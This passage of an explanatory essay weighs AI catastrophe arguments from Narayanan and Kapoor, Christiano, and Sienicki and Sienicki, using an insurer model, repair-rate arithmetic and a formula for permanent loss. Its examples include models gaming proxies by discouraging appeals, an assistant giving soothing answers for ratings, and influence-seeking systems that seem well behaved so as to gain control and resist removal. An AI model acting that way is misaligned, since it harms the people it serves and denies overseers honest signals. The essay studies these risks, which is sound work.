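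Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to trust a system with major jobs only after it has done minor ones reliably. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took its instructions this literally would never end up running a power grid. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers took more measurements.

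Slow adoption would limit the damage even from a flaw that nobody noticed for years. Suppose insurers adopt the flawed model at a steady pace, and somebody exposes the discouraging letters after five years. If all 1,000 insurers adopt it within the first two years, an extra 320,000 people will have gone without their money by then. If adoption takes 20 years, only 250 insurers will be using the model by then, and an extra 50,000 people will have gone without their money. The other 750 insurers will still have staff who can write a fair letter.

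It is hard to tell how fast AI is spreading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that people have taken up AI with unprecedented speed, but that it has had no clear effect on the economy as a whole. That could mean that institutions are slow to absorb it, or that they are still reorganising and the effects will come later. The paper also presents the opposing view that very capable AI could solve its own adoption problems by learning on the job, which electric motors could not do. Nearly all the insurers in the Bank of England's 2024 survey used AI for something, but a firm can use AI without depending on it.

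Testing systems on minor jobs first would stop the paperclip robot, but the insurers' model would pass every trial because appeals would fall. Christiano similarly worried that if people give more influence to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way for an influence-seeking system to gain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a comparable problem when they contrast transport with social media. If a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell what went wrong, and the company's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show what harm a social media feed has done. Narayanan and Kapoor think social media companies have arguably given too little attention to safety, and that regulators have been slow to act. Discouraging letters would probably be more like the feed, because their harm would be hard to show.

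### How ready society is to absorb a shock

Since nobody can predict every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They propose protecting infrastructure better, setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report failures, and encouraging competition between AI developers. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands.

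In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with people who fear correlated failure about the risks of uniformity. They warn that if many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit its weaknesses in all of them. They also accept that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and so they want to prevent any company or government from concentrating control in this way. But the essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis, so it doesn't cover one of Christiano's examples, in which an army's leaders give an order and nothing happens.

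Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor are less optimistic about governments in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against cyberattacks, and that organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't hold attackers back. Resilience is hard to achieve because it needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming.

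*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, a point it says should have been made clearer. For the insurers' customers, resilience would mean having someone whose regular job was to check whether people with good claims had been paid, since a stronger power grid would not help them.

### From a large harm to a permanent one

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a story of AI catastrophe has to identify the action that starts the trouble, the path by which the harm spreads, and the barriers that fail to stop it. If the story ends in permanent ruin, it also has to explain why any survivors could never recover. The paper distinguishes three such endings: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't rebuild, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Evidence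 that a failure can spread doesn't show that it would end in any of these.

The story of the insurers' letters meets the first part of this test. The problem starts with the developer's reward, and the copies spread it to 1,000 insurers. Appeals, managers' reports and comparisons with the industry average all fail to stop it. But the story ends with a great many people losing money, and a later government could still find and compensate them.

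Christiano describes a kind of starting event and a path to catastrophe, but he doesn't say which systems would fail or why the barriers between them would give way. He acknowledges that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. He argues that the damage would be permanent because the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards and people probably couldn't get rid of them. If no such systems were involved, something else would have to explain why the damage was permanent.

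One possibility is that the damage spreads faster than people can repair it. Suppose that *F* essential services, such as water plants and food warehouses, are out of action. Each week, a further *g* × *F* fail because they depended on those, and crews repair *c*. The number out of action a week later is

*F* + *gF* − *c*

which is lower than *F* if *F* is below *c*/*g*, and higher if *F* is above it. With 50 repairs a week and a *g* of 5%, the tipping point is 1,000 services. If 900 fail at the start, the crews will have repaired everything after about 47 weeks. If 1,100 fail, more than 2,200 will be out of action after a year.

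Correlation affects how many services fail at the start. Failures that came ten at a time would never get near the tipping point, but a flaw that struck 1,100 services at once would exceed it. If failures didn't spread, though, the same crews would clear all 1,100 in 22 weeks. Correlation alone therefore produces a large, sudden harm. That harm is uncorrectable only if it also spreads and repair can't keep up. An AI system that resisted correction would make repair even harder, but none of the four steps requires such a system.

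Even past the tipping point, the formula describes only the early weeks. Failures run out of new services to spread to, neighbouring countries send help, and people find ways to manage without what they have lost. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society that hasn't recovered by a certain date may still recover later.

The same flaw can also slow repair by disabling the repairers. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that several safeguards may fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. After the 1970 corn blight, breeders still had plants with ordinary cytoplasm, and after the CrowdStrike outage, technicians could still delete the faulty file by hand. If the crews in the example relied on the same model to find faults and order parts, *c* might fall from 50 to 20 in the week that the services failed. The tipping point would then drop from 1,000 services to 400.

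Some people expect institutions to learn in time, as they did with aviation and nuclear power. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a substantial reason to be cautious about predicting catastrophe. Those cases show that institutions can adapt, but they don't establish that institutions will adapt before a particular danger arrives. The paper's analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

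### Permanent harm without a disaster

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the chance of a permanent loss into two parts:

*P*(permanent loss) = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Here *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent endings after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe had a 5% chance and *Q* were 98%, the first part would be 5% × 2% = 0.1%. A 1% chance that people gradually lost control without any disaster would be ten times as large.

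A gamed proxy seems more likely to do lasting damage in this gradual way. In the first half of Christiano's account, water plants keep working, but people lose the ability to notice and correct mistakes because the institutions that would correct them also rely on models that pursue proxies. Suppose the insurers' regulator sorts complaints with a model whose developer rewarded it for closing cases quickly. A claimant asks an AI assistant whether to appeal, and the assistant has learned that users give soothing answers higher ratings. A newspaper's model picks stories that readers will click on, so it passes over unpaid roof claims. These models could come from different companies and have different flaws, but each would make the letters less likely to come to light.

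Even so, people who hand over decisions can usually take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining it. A homeowner can still see that her roof leaks and that nobody has paid for it. A reporter who visited 50 such homes could expose the letters without using a model. The harm would be permanent only if checks like these stopped working almost everywhere and nobody could restore them.

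Christiano thinks a gamed proxy could lead to catastrophe, because trial and error would keep making AI systems better at manipulation until human reasoning could no longer compete. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments in which people give a small bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. If they are right, a homeowner who knows what she is owed should be hard to talk out of it. But she may fail to appeal without being persuaded of anything, if she stops reading the insurers' letters before the part about her right of appeal.
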